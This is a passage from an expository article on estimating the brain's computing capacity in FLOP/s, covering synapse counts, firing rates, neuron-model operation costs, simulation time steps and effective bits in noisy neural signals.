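# Converting Analog, Noisy, Low-Precision Neural Signals into Digital Operation Counts

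## Signals, spikes and arithmetic operations

Researchers estimate the human brain's computing capacity in arithmetic operations per second, the measure engineers use to rate computers. They use these estimates to forecast when artificial intelligence might match human abilities, to judge what hardware a simulated brain would need, or to guess how many digital minds the world's computers could run. The brain stores no digital numbers. Its cells work with voltages, chemical concentrations and brief electrical pulses, and much of their activity varies by chance from moment to moment. Any figure in operations per second is therefore a translation of these processes, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out before adopting a value from an older survey, Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith wrote the survey for the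 grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and it remains the usual starting point for such estimates.

### From one spike to the next

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Short branches called dendrites receive most of its input, and a long fibre, the axon, carries its output. Pumps in the cell's outer membrane keep the concentrations of ions (charged atoms such as sodium and potassium) different inside and outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane, called the membrane potential. Inputs raise or lower this potential by small amounts, and it varies continuously.

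When the membrane potential crosses a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the neuron produces a spike, a brief pulse that travels down the axon. A spike is all-or-nothing, but it can occur at any point in continuous time. Carlsmith mentions some evidence that finer details of the voltage in the axon also affect the next cell, but the standard estimates ignore this and treat the spike as a yes-or-no event.

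The axon splits into many branches, each of which ends at a synapse, a junction with another neuron. A spike reaching one synapse is called a spike arrival, and it is the basic event in most estimates. The arriving spike lets calcium into the axon's ending, and the calcium can cause a vesicle, a packet of chemical transmitter, to empty into the gap between the cells. Release is random, and at synapses in the central nervous system each arrival triggers it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, according to *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*. Measurements in living animals suggest values near the low end.

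If transmitter crosses the gap, it binds to receptors on the receiving neuron and opens channels that shift the neuron's membrane potential. The signal is now continuous again, since the shift rises and decays over several milliseconds and varies in size from one occasion to the next. Neuroscientists summarise its average size in one number, the synaptic weight, which is positive for synapses that bring the receiving neuron closer to firing and negative for those that move it further from firing. The shifts from many synapses combine, and if they carry the membrane potential over the threshold, the receiving neuron fires.

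Noise enters this chain from several sources. *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* describes how ion channels, which are single protein molecules, flip between open and closed states under thermal agitation. The current through a patch of membrane therefore fluctuates even when the input is constant. Transmitter release is noisy because it often fails and because vesicles vary slightly in their effect. Background input, the irregular stream of spikes from the rest of the network, makes the receiving cell's voltage fluctuate. *Volterra dendritic stimulus processors and biophysical spike generators with intrinsic noise sources* lists all three sources. In a typical large cortical neuron, random synaptic input is the largest of these sources and channel noise is the second largest, according to *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval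 coding*.

Some of the variability may not be noise, because a recorded neuron can seem erratic when it is responding to cells that nobody is recording. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* raises this possibility and notes that cortical neurons respond very reliably to current injected straight into the cell body. But injected current bypasses the synapses, where most of the randomness arises, and the paper holds that a large part of cortical variability is noise the brain generates internally.

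### Numbers and operations in a computer

A computer stores each value in a fixed number of bits, each 0 or 1. With *n* bits it can distinguish 2^*n* values, so 4 bits give 16 and 8 bits give 256. An integer format spaces these values evenly. A floating-point format works like scientific notation, with some bits holding the significant digits and others holding an exponent that sets the position of the point. It covers a wide range, with fine steps near zero and coarse steps for large numbers. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits, and the 16-bit "half-precision" format keeps about three.

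A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. The definition doesn't specify how many bits the numbers have, so two machines with the same FLOP/s may work at very different precisions. An 8-bit operation counts as one FLOP, just as a 32-bit operation does, though it needs much less circuitry. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for the events at a synapse.

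Artificial neural networks spend most of their effort on a pair of operations called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. An artificial neuron with inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, computes the sum

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

by multiplying each input by its weight and adding the product to a running total. That takes one MAC per input, which engineers usually count as two FLOP.

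A biological spike is either present or absent, so *x* is 1 or 0 and no multiplication is needed. When a spike arrives, the computer adds the weight to the membrane potential, and otherwise it does nothing. The simplest model of a spike arrival therefore takes one FLOP. Researchers who instead liken an artificial neuron's input to a firing *rate* need the multiplication, but one rate stands for several spikes, so, as Carlsmith observes, each spike probably takes fewer than two FLOP.

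### The basic formula

Most estimates multiply how often the basic event happens by what it costs:

operations per second = spike arrivals per second × operations per arrival

spike arrivals per second = number of synapses × average firing rate

Nobody has counted the synapses of a whole human brain. Carlsmith uses a range of 10^14 to 10^15, based on roughly 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The neuron count is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the familiar figure of 86 billion to four male brains, found a second study of five female brains with a much lower average, and concluded that the data are consistent with anything from 61 to 99 billion. That range spans less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of ten for the synapse count.

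The firing rate has been harder to estimate. Several older estimates put it near 100 spikes per second (100 Hz), including one Nick Bostrom published in 1998. Single neurons can fire that fast for a short time, but the average over all neurons must be far lower because the brain could not supply the energy.

*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) estimates from measurements of glucose use that the human neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, uses 3.4×10^21 molecules per minute of ATP, the fuel of cells. About half of that drives the ion pumps. The pumps use most of their share to keep cells at their resting voltage, which leaves 3.9×10^20 molecules per minute to reverse the ion flows that spikes cause. Each spike, including its effects at thousands of synapses, requires 2.2×10^9 of these molecules, so the 1.9×10^10 neurons can fire an average of 0.16 spikes per second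 each. When Lennie chose generous values for the main uncertain parameters at once, the average rose only to 0.94. On the best estimates, an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, 13 would use more than the whole body does, and 100 would require 79 times the cortex's normal supply.

Energy budgets of this kind originally assumed that a spike lets in four times the theoretical minimum of sodium, a figure from the squid giant axon. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, replaced this factor with 1.24, the value measured in mammalian cortical neurons. In Lennie's budget, the new factor reduces the energy used per spike by a little over a quarter and raises the sustainable rate from 0.16 Hz to about 0.22 Hz, still far below 100 Hz. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* accepts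 the correction but adds that the classic budgets may have underestimated the energy used to recycle vesicles, which would lower the sustainable rate again.

Recordings often show higher firing rates because electrodes find the cells that fire. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates that this bias is about a factor of ten, since around 90% of neurons seem to be nearly silent, and considers an average much above one spike per second unlikely. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Lennie's limit applies to the neocortex, so extending it to the whole brain is an extrapolation. Other regions fire at different rates; for the cerebellum, Howarth and colleagues use 50 spikes per second for the large output neurons and 3 for the very numerous small ones.

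With these inputs the arithmetic is short:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second

As a rough check using Lennie's figures, 475,000 cubic millimetres of neocortex with 7×10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre contains about 3.3×10^14 synapses. At 0.16 spikes per second each, they receive about 5×10^13 spikes per second in total, which is well within the range.

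At one FLOP per arrival, 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second require 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's shorter piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), allows up to 100 FLOP per arrival to leave room for complications. The formula also omits the computation needed to work out when each neuron fires. A neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses and the firing rates above receives between 100 and 10,000 arrivals per second. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, or 4,000 to 40,000 per second, for one of the simplest spiking models of a neuron. So if a computer updates every neuron each millisecond and uses one FLOP per arrival, the neurons can easily require more FLOP than the synapses, even though the synapses outnumber them by thousands to one.

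### Three targets for a conversion

The number and precision of the operations needed for each spike arrival depend on what the digital version has to preserve. The loosest target is task performance, which requires the computer to do as well as a person at tasks such as recognising a face or writing a program, by any method. A stricter target is the input-output behaviour of each cell, which requires every modelled neuron, given the same arriving spikes, to fire with the same probability and timing as the real one. The strictest target is the exact physical trajectory that every voltage and channel actually followed.

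A hypothetical example shows how much signals, spikes and arithmetic operations differ. Suppose a neuron fires when its input raises the membrane potential by 8.5 millivolts. Stimulus A sends one spike to each of twenty synapses, each with a weight of 0.4371 millivolts, and noise makes each contribution vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 millivolts. The average total is 8.74 millivolts, and the neuron fires on about 71% of trials. Stimulus B reaches only ten of the synapses and practically never makes the neuron fire.

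Storing the weights, which lie between 0 and 1 millivolt, in steps of 0.1 millivolt takes 4 bits and rounds 0.4371 to 0.4. The average total for A drops to 8.0 and the neuron fires on only about 13% of trials, so the model is a poor copy of the cell. It may still work well for telling A from B. Among a hundred such neurons with independent noise, about thirteen fire for A and none for B, so a later stage that detects any activity will almost never be wrong. Steps of 0.01 millivolt take 7 bits and round the weight to 0.44. The neuron then fires on about 75% of trials, close to the real cell's rate.

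No number of bits in the weight is enough to reproduce the exact trajectory, because what happened on a particular trial depended on twenty random deviations, and the weight, being an average, contains none of them. A more detailed model would not recover them either. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of individual atoms reach a few microseconds at best, while the opening of a channel often takes milliseconds or longer. Even with unlimited computing power, such a simulation would produce a possible course of events, not the one that occurred, unless it began from the position and speed of every molecule. It would be strange to demand the exact trajectory from a computer, since a second run of the same brain would not reproduce it either.

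Carlsmith aims to match the brain's task performance. Zanichelli and colleagues make a related distinction between a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, and an emulation, which matches them by implementing the same internal causes "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Because someone has to choose the level, even an emulation falls well short of reproducing the system's exact trajectory. For the same reason, Carlsmith distrusts talk of the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain, and compares it to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. One can work out how many bricks would be enough for a bridge that carries the same traffic, though a better design might need fewer.

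Anyone who converts neural signals into operations has to settle the following, whether or not the published estimate mentions it:

- which target the digital version must meet;
- how many synapses the brain has, and how often the average neuron fires;
- whether to charge operations only when a spike arrives or at every time step of a simulation, which for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and steps of one millisecond means 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second;
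- how many effective bits a weight or a membrane potential carries, that is, how many bits a noise-free number would need to match its precision;
- whether an arrival that releases no transmitter counts as an operation;
- whether the computer must imitate the noise or may leave it out;
- whether every neuron needs its own variables, or one set can stand for a group of noisy neurons that carry the same signal;
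- how many digital steps to allow for something the cell gets from its physics, such as the rise and decay of a synaptic current;
- which unit to report, since a FLOP, a MAC and an 8-bit addition are different amounts of work.

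## Turning continuous membrane voltage into time steps and events

A membrane potential has a value at every instant, but a computer can calculate only a finite number of values. A programmer can recompute the voltage at regular intervals, called time steps, or only when an event, usually an arriving spike, affects the cell. This choice changes the total operation count far more in a simulation of 10^14 synapses than in a simulation of one neuron.

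### One step of a leaky membrane

The leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest models of a spiking neuron, treats the membrane as a circuit that stores charge and slowly leaks it. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, give its equation in the standard form:

τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *E*) + *RI*

*V* is the membrane potential, *E* its resting value, *R* the membrane's resistance and *I* the input current. Without input, the leak shrinks the distance between *V* and *E* by 63% in each time constant τ. When *V* reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets *V* to a lower value.

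Euler's method, the simplest way to solve such an equation numerically, pretends that the voltage changes at a constant rate throughout a step of length Δ*t*:

new *V* = *V* + (Δ*t*/τ) × [*RI* − (*V* − *E*)]

With a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a step of 1 millisecond, Δ*t*/τ is 0.05. Suppose the cell has a resting voltage of −65 millivolts, is now at −55 millivolts and receives no input. The step changes its voltage by 0.05 × (−10), or −0.5 millivolts, so the new value is −55.5 millivolts.

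If *RI* is already stored as a single number, the update takes two subtractions, one multiplication and one addition. Comparing the result with the threshold brings the total to five operations. The same update can be counted as one MAC if *V* stands for the distance from rest and the programmer works out the constants in advance, because the new value is then 0.95*V* plus a scaled input. *Beyond Low-Pass Dynamics* (2026), a paper on networks of spiking neurons, counts one MAC for this step.

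### Error and cost as the step shrinks

Without input, the exact solution is an exponential decay. A membrane that starts 10 millivolts above rest is 3.679 millivolts above it after 20 milliseconds. Euler's method gives the following values, with the cost calculated at 5 FLOP per step:

| Time step | Steps in 20 ms | Distance from rest after 20 ms | Error | FLOP per neuron per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
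| 5 ms | 4 | 3.164 mV | 14% | 1,000 |
| 1 ms | 20 | 3.585 mV | 2.6% | 5,000 |
| 0.1 ms | 200 | 3.670 mV | 0.25% | 50,000 |
| 0.01 ms | 2,000 | 3.678 mV | 0.025% | 500,000 |

Making the time step ten times shorter reduces the error about tenfold but takes ten times as many operations. Steps longer than 40 milliseconds, twice the time constant, fail because each one overshoots the resting value and lands farther from it than it started, so the voltage grows without limit.

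Better numerical methods ease the trade-off between accuracy and computation. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method evaluates the equation four times per step and combines the results. On this example, a 5-millisecond step then gives an error of only 0.004%, for about as much arithmetic as Euler's method needs at 1 millisecond. That figure applies to a smooth stretch of voltage, but a real neuron's input arrives in jumps, and a program that checks only every 5 milliseconds can misplace a spike by that much. Bossard and colleagues therefore list the precision of spike times as a separate limit on step size, alongside stability and the error within each step. Valadez Godinez, Sossa Azuela and Santiago Montero, in *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*, note that the spike mechanism also substantially affects both accuracy and the amount of computation,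 which generally grows as a power of the number of steps.

The acceptable error depends on what the simulation is meant to reproduce. It probably can't match every spike of a living network for long, however small the time step, because one extra spike can change the later firing of many cells.

### Skipping the steps

For a leaky membrane, a programmer can avoid the error of Euler's method. Over any interval *t* without input, the distance from rest shrinks by a factor of exactly *e*^(−*t*/τ). For a 1-millisecond step that factor is 0.9512, and using it in place of Euler's 0.95 makes every input-free step exact without extra computation.

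The same formula works for intervals of any length, so the program can wait until the next spike arrives to update the neuron. It then calculates the time since the last update, shrinks the voltage's distance from rest by the factor the formula gives for that time, adds the synaptic weight and checks the threshold. If each arriving spike makes the voltage jump instantly, the voltage can cross the threshold only when a spike arrives, so checking only then misses no output spikes.

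This is exact, but it doesn't always take less computation than fixed time steps. Operation counts in this field usually count an exponential as 10 FLOP, which brings one arrival to about 15 FLOP. A neuron that receives 100 arrivals per second then needs 1,500 FLOP per second, compared with 5,100 using 1-millisecond steps and one addition per arrival. At 10,000 arrivals per second, it needs 150,000 FLOP per second, compared with 15,000 using time steps. The two methods need the same amount of computation at roughly 360 arrivals per second, which is within the plausible range for a human neuron. A table of precomputed exponentials would raise that threshold.

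Models with more realistic spikes have nonlinear equations and no such formula. Zanichelli and colleagues observe that the Hodgkin–Huxley model in particular is hard to convert to event-driven form because its variables never stop changing.

### How many bits the update needs

Short steps also require more precision, because the computer has to store the tiny voltage change each one makes. An 8-bit integer format with a spacing of 0.1 millivolts covers a range of 25.6 millivolts and rounds any change smaller than 0.05 millivolts to zero. With a step of 1 millisecond, the leak removes one twentieth of the voltage's distance from rest, so it stops working when the voltage is within 1 millivolt of rest. With a step of 0.1 milliseconds, it removes only one two-hundredth, so it stops working within 10 millivolts of rest.

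To bring this sticking point down to 0.1 millivolts, the format needs 12 bits at the longer step and 15 at the shorter one. Making the step ten times shorter always requires about 3.3 more bits, so shortening it without adding bits can make the simulation worse.

Floating-point numbers have the same problem if the program stores the voltage itself. Half-precision numbers between 32 and 64 are 0.031 apart, so a cell that rests at −65 millivolts and updates every 0.1 milliseconds gets stuck about 3 millivolts above rest. Storing the distance from rest instead removes the problem at that time step, because floating-point numbers are closer together near zero. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit operations when estimating computing requirements but 32-bit variables when estimating memory.

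Another remedy is stochastic rounding, in which the computer rounds up or down at random rather than to the nearest available value, with probabilities that make the average correct. If the leak should remove 0.025 millivolts and the spacing is 0.1, the computer removes 0.1 on a quarter of the steps and nothing on the rest. The 8-bit membrane then drains at the correct average rate, but the rounding adds noise. The noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.16 millivolts at 1-millisecond steps, but it can reach 0.5 millivolts at 0.1-millisecond steps.

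The bits in this calculation describe the precision of the arithmetic. A simulation may need 15 bits to add up thousands of small changes, even if noise limits any reading of the cell's voltage to 6 or 7 bits.

### What different neuron models cost

Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, supplied the operation counts that most later estimates use. Izhikevich assumed Euler's method, chose a time step for each model that gave reasonable accuracy, and counted the operations needed to simulate 1 millisecond. The leaky integrate-and-fire model takes four operations and a comparison. Izhikevich's own model adds a second variable for the cell's recovery after a spike and takes 13 operations. The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses four equations to describe the opening and closing of sodium and potassium channels. It needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds to trace the shape of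 each spike, and each step takes 120 operations, for a total of 1,200 per millisecond.

Bossard and colleagues recently repeated the exercise with the same conventions and added the adaptive exponential model, which has two variables and one exponential. Multiplying each figure by 1,000 milliseconds and 10^11 neurons gives totals for a brain, with synapses left out:

| Model | FLOP per step | Step | FLOP per ms | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
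|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 5 | 1 ms | 5 | 5×10^14 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 13 | 1.3×10^15 |
| Adaptive exponential | 28 | 0.1 ms | 280 | 2.8×10^16 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1,200 | 1.2×10^17 |

A Hodgkin–Huxley step takes 24 times as many operations as an integrate-and-fire step. The other factor of ten in the totals comes from the Hodgkin–Huxley model's shorter time step.

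The counts also depend on how many FLOP each operation counts as. A Hodgkin–Huxley step takes 120 FLOP when each of its six exponentials counts as 10. *Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models* (2026), a survey, counts any basic operation, including an exponential, as one FLOP, which would reduce the total to 66. It still gives 5 and 13 FLOP for the two models with the lowest counts.

Izhikevich compares the models on 20 kinds of firing behaviour, such as bursts and delayed spikes. The leaky integrate-and-fire model needs the least computation, but he calls it "one of the worst models to use in simulations" because it reproduces so few of these behaviours. His own model can produce all 20, apparently with a ninetieth of the computation Hodgkin–Huxley needs.

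The Izhikevich model's figure of 13 FLOP depends on the 1-millisecond step. Skocik and Long's *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models* compares the three main models after finding how short the step must be for an accurate solution. It solves them with Euler's method, the Runge–Kutta method and a variant of Euler's method that treats exponential decay exactly. The leaky integrate-and-fire model still needed the least computation, but the Izhikevich and Hodgkin–Huxley models needed about the same amount. Zanichelli and colleagues give 10 to 40 FLOP per millisecond for a coarse simulation of the Izhikevich model and hundreds to thousands for an accurate one, and they warn that the model's behaviour changes with the step. So 13 FLOP is enough to reproduce the range of firing patterns but not to solve the equations precisely. That may be enough for an estimate aimed at task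 performance, since nobody has shown that the brain depends on the exact solution of Izhikevich's equations.

### Every step or every arrival

A clock-driven simulation updates everything at every step. For the brain's synapses, that means the 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second mentioned earlier with 1-millisecond steps, and ten times as many with 0.1-millisecond steps. Event-driven counting includes only the 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, a synapse receives a spike in only one of every 1,000 to 10,000 millisecond steps, but a clock-driven simulation also updates it in all the others.

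Carlsmith found that various experts use the clock-driven figure by default, but he counts no operations for a synapse between incoming spikes as long as its weight stays constant. This seems right. Even a synapse with a slowly changing variable, such as a supply of transmitter that recovers after use, rarely needs updating at every time step. If the recovery follows a known curve, the program can calculate it when the next spike arrives, just as it can for a leaky membrane. The larger, clock-driven figure comes from how the program is written and isn't a requirement of the synapse.

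Many simulators mix the two methods, updating neurons by the clock and synapses by events. Bossard and colleagues express the cost of this mixture in a formula that, in slightly simplified form, reads:

FLOP/s = (neurons × FLOP per update) / Δ*t* + arrivals per second × FLOP per arrival

The time step appears only in the first term. Halving it doubles the arithmetic for the neurons and leaves the arithmetic for the synapses unchanged, because the number of spikes per second doesn't depend on the step length. For 10^11 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the first term is 5×10^14 FLOP/s with a 1-millisecond step and 5×10^15 FLOP/s with a 0.1-millisecond step. At one FLOP per spike arrival, the second term is 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s with either step. With the shorter step, the neurons need more arithmetic than the synapses throughout that range.

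Bossard and colleagues also calculate the network size at which synapses start to account for most of the computation, about 5,000 neurons for the model that needs the least computation at 1-millisecond steps. That threshold doesn't apply to a brain, because it assumes that each neuron connects to a tenth of all the others, so that synapses multiply faster than neurons as the network grows. In a brain, synapses account for most of the computation when a neuron receives more than about 5,000 spikes per second.

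Zanichelli and colleagues point out that most software for graphics processors still lacks the basic operations for event-driven processing, and that tracking events in a dense network with many spikes can take as much work as it saves. A machine may therefore have to perform far more operations than the event-driven count, with the excess due to that machine and its software.

### The time course of a synaptic current

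Counting one FLOP per spike arrival treats the spike's effect as an instant jump and omits the gradual rise and decay of the synaptic current. In 2010, the circuit engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar assumed that reproducing this rise and decay takes at least 40 FLOP per arrival, describing it as a second-order filter response lasting 20 milliseconds. A filter here is a rule that turns a brief input into a longer, smoother output, and a second-order filter needs two internal variables, typically one for the rise and one for the decay. Sarpeshkar multiplied the 40 FLOP by at least 10^15 synaptic operations per second, added the computation for learning and firing decisions, and reached a lower bound of 6×10^16 FLOP/s for the brain.

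Carlsmith was unsure exactly what the 40 FLOPs cover. One way to get 40 is to compute two exponential decays over 20 milliseconds in 1-millisecond steps, with one multiplication per decay at each step.

If a program calculates the decay of each synaptic current separately, it can avoid most of that work. Exponential decay is linear, so the sum of many currents from synapses of the same type decays in the same way as each of them. The program can therefore keep one pair of variables for all synapses of the same type on a neuron. Each arrival takes two additions, one for each variable, and the program decays the pair once per step however many spikes have arrived. For a simpler version with one excitatory and one inhibitory variable, Bossard and colleagues allow about 8 FLOP per neuron per step. With 1-millisecond steps and 10^11 neurons, that comes to 8×10^14 FLOP/s, compared with 4×10^14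 to 4×10^16 FLOP/s for 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second at 40 FLOP each. Sharing variables takes fewer operations for any neuron that receives more than about 200 arrivals per second.

The shortcut works only if synapses share a time course and their effects simply add. NMDA receptors, an important type, break the second condition. Their current depends on the nearby membrane voltage, so two inputs to the same dendritic branch can reinforce each other in a way that inputs to different branches do not. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted nevertheless expected that a model could easily summarise synaptic time courses or leave them out, while another stressed the complications from NMDA receptors.

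### Networks fitted to a detailed neuron

To study the complexity of dendrites, Beniaguev, Segev and London fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron of the cortex, and recorded its output. They then trained a deep artificial network to predict that output millisecond by millisecond. The network had seven layers with 128 channels each and slid filters over the recent history of the inputs. Carlsmith reports that it explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage at the cell body, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts. When given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it ranked them correctly 99% of the time.

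Carlsmith estimates that deep networks of this kind need 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per cell. This one is at the high end of that range, needing about ten million FLOP per simulated millisecond. Giving each of 10^11 neurons such a network would take about 10^21 FLOP/s, roughly 8,000 times the Hodgkin–Huxley total.

The result shows that a network of this size is enough to imitate the model cell, but it is weak evidence of how much computation the cell requires. By Izhikevich's count, simulating a neuron as 1,000 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments would take about 1.2×10^9 FLOP/s, so the network may well need more computation than the simulation it imitates.

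*The ELM Neuron* (2023) introduced a better-suited design, the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, which matches the detailed cell's input-output behaviour with fewer than 10,000 trainable parameters. It keeps a set of internal variables that decay slowly, like leaky membranes with long time constants, and combines its synaptic inputs in two nonlinear layers. If a computer uses each parameter in one MAC per millisecond, the model needs at most about 2×10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 2×10^18 FLOP/s for 10^11 cells. This is about 1/500 of the earlier estimate for the same neuron, and nothing suggests that it is the minimum either.

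All these networks reproduce another simulation, and living cells are a harder test. In a study Carlsmith lists, Naud and colleagues injected noisy currents into the cell body and main dendrite of real layer 5 neurons and tried to predict the spikes with a two-compartment model. The predicted spikes coincided with the real ones at a rate of 50%, or 72% after correcting for variation in the cell's responses to the same input. The simple model missed a good part of the predictable behaviour, and the experiment bypassed the thousands of synapses through which a neuron normally receives its input.

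### Skocik and Long's method applied to whole brains

Zanichelli and colleagues use Skocik and Long's method to estimate the operations needed for neurons and synapses in two scenarios. They count the operations in the equations for one neuron and one synapse, multiply each count by the number of neurons or synapses in the animal, and add the results. The simpler scenario combines leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with synapses whose current rises and decays along a fixed curve. The more complex one gives each neuron five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments and uses Tsodyks–Markram synapses, whose supply of transmitter drains with use and recovers over time. Neither scenario includes long-term learning, so the simulated brain could not form new memories.

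Each scenario has a clock-driven version, typically with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and an event-driven one. In the complex scenario, only the synapses become event-driven, while the neurons stay on the clock. The total still drops by several orders of magnitude for every animal considered, because synapses account for most of the clock-driven operations, but it remains large. Using Izhikevich's 1,200 FLOP per millisecond for each compartment, 10^11 neurons with five compartments each need 6×10^17 FLOP/s before any synapse is counted.

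The method is transparent, so anyone can replace a number and recalculate. Its weakest input is the synapse estimate because, as Zanichelli and colleagues concede, far fewer studies have measured the computation needed for synapse models than for neuron models. Their totals also cover only the core equations, while memory and the connections between chips often limit real simulations more than arithmetic does.

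### Spike generation as analog-to-digital conversion

Programmers convert a neuron's signals to digital form to simulate it, but some neuroscientists propose that the neuron itself already performs an analog-to-digital conversion. On their hypothesis, the mechanism that generates spikes encodes the smoothed sum of the synaptic currents as a train of yes-or-no pulses, from which the receiving neurons can recover the current by simple linear filtering.

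A converter has to sample a signal at more than twice its highest frequency. Engineers often sample much faster than that, a technique called oversampling, and use only one bit per sample. Neurons seem to do something similar. Dendrites smooth out fast changes in the input, yet spike timing is about ten times more precise than the smoothed signal would require.

Oversampling works best with noise shaping, which carries the error of each sample over to the next. Suppose an idealised neuron without a leak gains 0.3 of its threshold every millisecond and subtracts one full threshold whenever it fires. It fires in the 4th, 7th and 10th milliseconds, then repeats this pattern. After 1,000 milliseconds, its spike count is within one of the correct 300. A neuron that fired randomly, with a 30% chance each millisecond, would typically miss by about 14. Real neurons can only approximate the ideal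 because they leak and a fixed reset discards part of the remainder. Recordings from three classes of neurons still show signs of noise shaping, with less error at the low frequencies that matter to the receiving cell and more at the high frequencies it filters out.

If the hypothesis holds, the individual spike is a poor unit for counting operations because it is one coarse sample of a slower signal. A digital designer would replace many one-bit samples with fewer numbers of several bits each and could use longer time steps. This would not work for parts of some sensory systems, such as the circuits barn owls use to locate sounds, where the timing of single spikes carries information to within a millisecond or less. A simulation of those cells would have to preserve that timing.

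## How many bits a noisy neural signal carries

Noise limits the precision of a neuron's signals, however many bits a simulation uses for its arithmetic. If a voltage fluctuates randomly by a millivolt, digits that specify it to a thousandth of a millivolt mostly record the fluctuation. Researchers state the useful precision in effective bits, but they calculate these in several ways, and the results can differ by almost two bits for the same measurement.

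### Three formulas for effective bits

The simplest method divides the signal's range by the standard deviation of the noise:

bits = log₂(range / noise)

If the noise is 1% of the range, the ratio is 100 and the result is 6.6 bits. The formula counts how many levels fit into the range when neighbouring levels are one standard deviation of the noise apart. At that spacing, readings from neighbouring levels overlap heavily, and an observer deciding which of two neighbours produced a reading will be right only 69% of the time. Nobody could therefore recover the full 6.6 bits from a single reading.

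Claude Shannon's information theory gives the average amount that one reading reveals about the signal:

bits = ½ log₂(1 + SNR)

SNR is the signal's variance divided by the noise's variance. The formula is exact when signal and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution. Applying it to the example requires an assumption about how the signal's values are distributed. If they are spread evenly across the range, their variance is range²/12, the SNR is 833, and the formula gives 4.85 bits. Because an even spread isn't a normal distribution, the true figure is about a quarter of a bit lower.

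The last method compares the noise with the rounding error of a digital number. A format with spacing Δ changes each value by up to Δ/2 in either direction, and if the errors are equally likely anywhere in that interval, their variance is Δ²/12. This equals the variance of the noise when the spacing is 3.46 times the noise's standard deviation:

bits = log₂(range / (3.46 × noise))

For the example, that gives 29 levels, or 4.85 bits again. The match with Shannon's formula is no accident. When the signal lies evenly across its range, the SNR is the square of this number of levels, so the two results differ only because Shannon adds 1 to the SNR. The addition matters when the noise is large:

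| Noise as a share of the range | log₂(range/noise) | ½ log₂(1 + SNR) | Matching the rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 0.5 | below 0 |

The most direct way to convert a neural signal into digital form is to choose the number of bits that makes the rounding error equal to the signal's noise. If the computer also imitates the noise, the two errors combine and the total standard deviation rises by 41%. Two extra bits reduce that increase to 3%.

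The method works only if rounding errors behave like noise, varying independently from one value to the next. In the earlier example of a neuron with twenty equal synapses, 4-bit storage rounded every weight down by the same amount, which cut the chance of firing from 71% to 13%. If the twenty weights had differed, their errors would have partly cancelled, typically leaving the chance of firing between 60% and 80%. A stored weight also has the same rounding error every time a spike arrives, whereas noise averages out over many arrivals.

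Published bit counts for the brain measure different things. Some measure how precisely a synapse keeps its weight over hours or days. Others measure the precision of a single spike's effect at the synapse, which is far lower because neurotransmitter release is random. A third kind, information per spike, measures how much can be learned from a spike about a stimulus or another neuron's activity, and much of this information can lie in the spike's timing.

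### Pairs of synapses with the same history

The best-known figure for stored weights, 4.7 bits per synapse, comes from anatomy. Many excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, which are small knobs on the dendrite with a head and a thin neck. Stronger synapses generally have larger spine heads.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked for synapses that should have the same strength. The brain adjusts a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects. When one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite, both receive the same spikes and share a history of activity in the receiving neuron. Any difference in their sizes therefore indicates how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size.

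The team used electron microscope images to reconstruct a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus. It contained 449 synapses, including 287 on complete spines, and yielded ten suitable pairs. Another seven came from two other rats. The team left out one group of three synapses on a single axon swelling, where the middle spine was larger than its neighbours.

The researchers measured the spread within each pair by dividing the standard deviation of the two head volumes by their average. The median spread was 8.3%, and small spines matched as closely as large ones. Spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites had a spread of 39% and were no more alike than spines paired at random.

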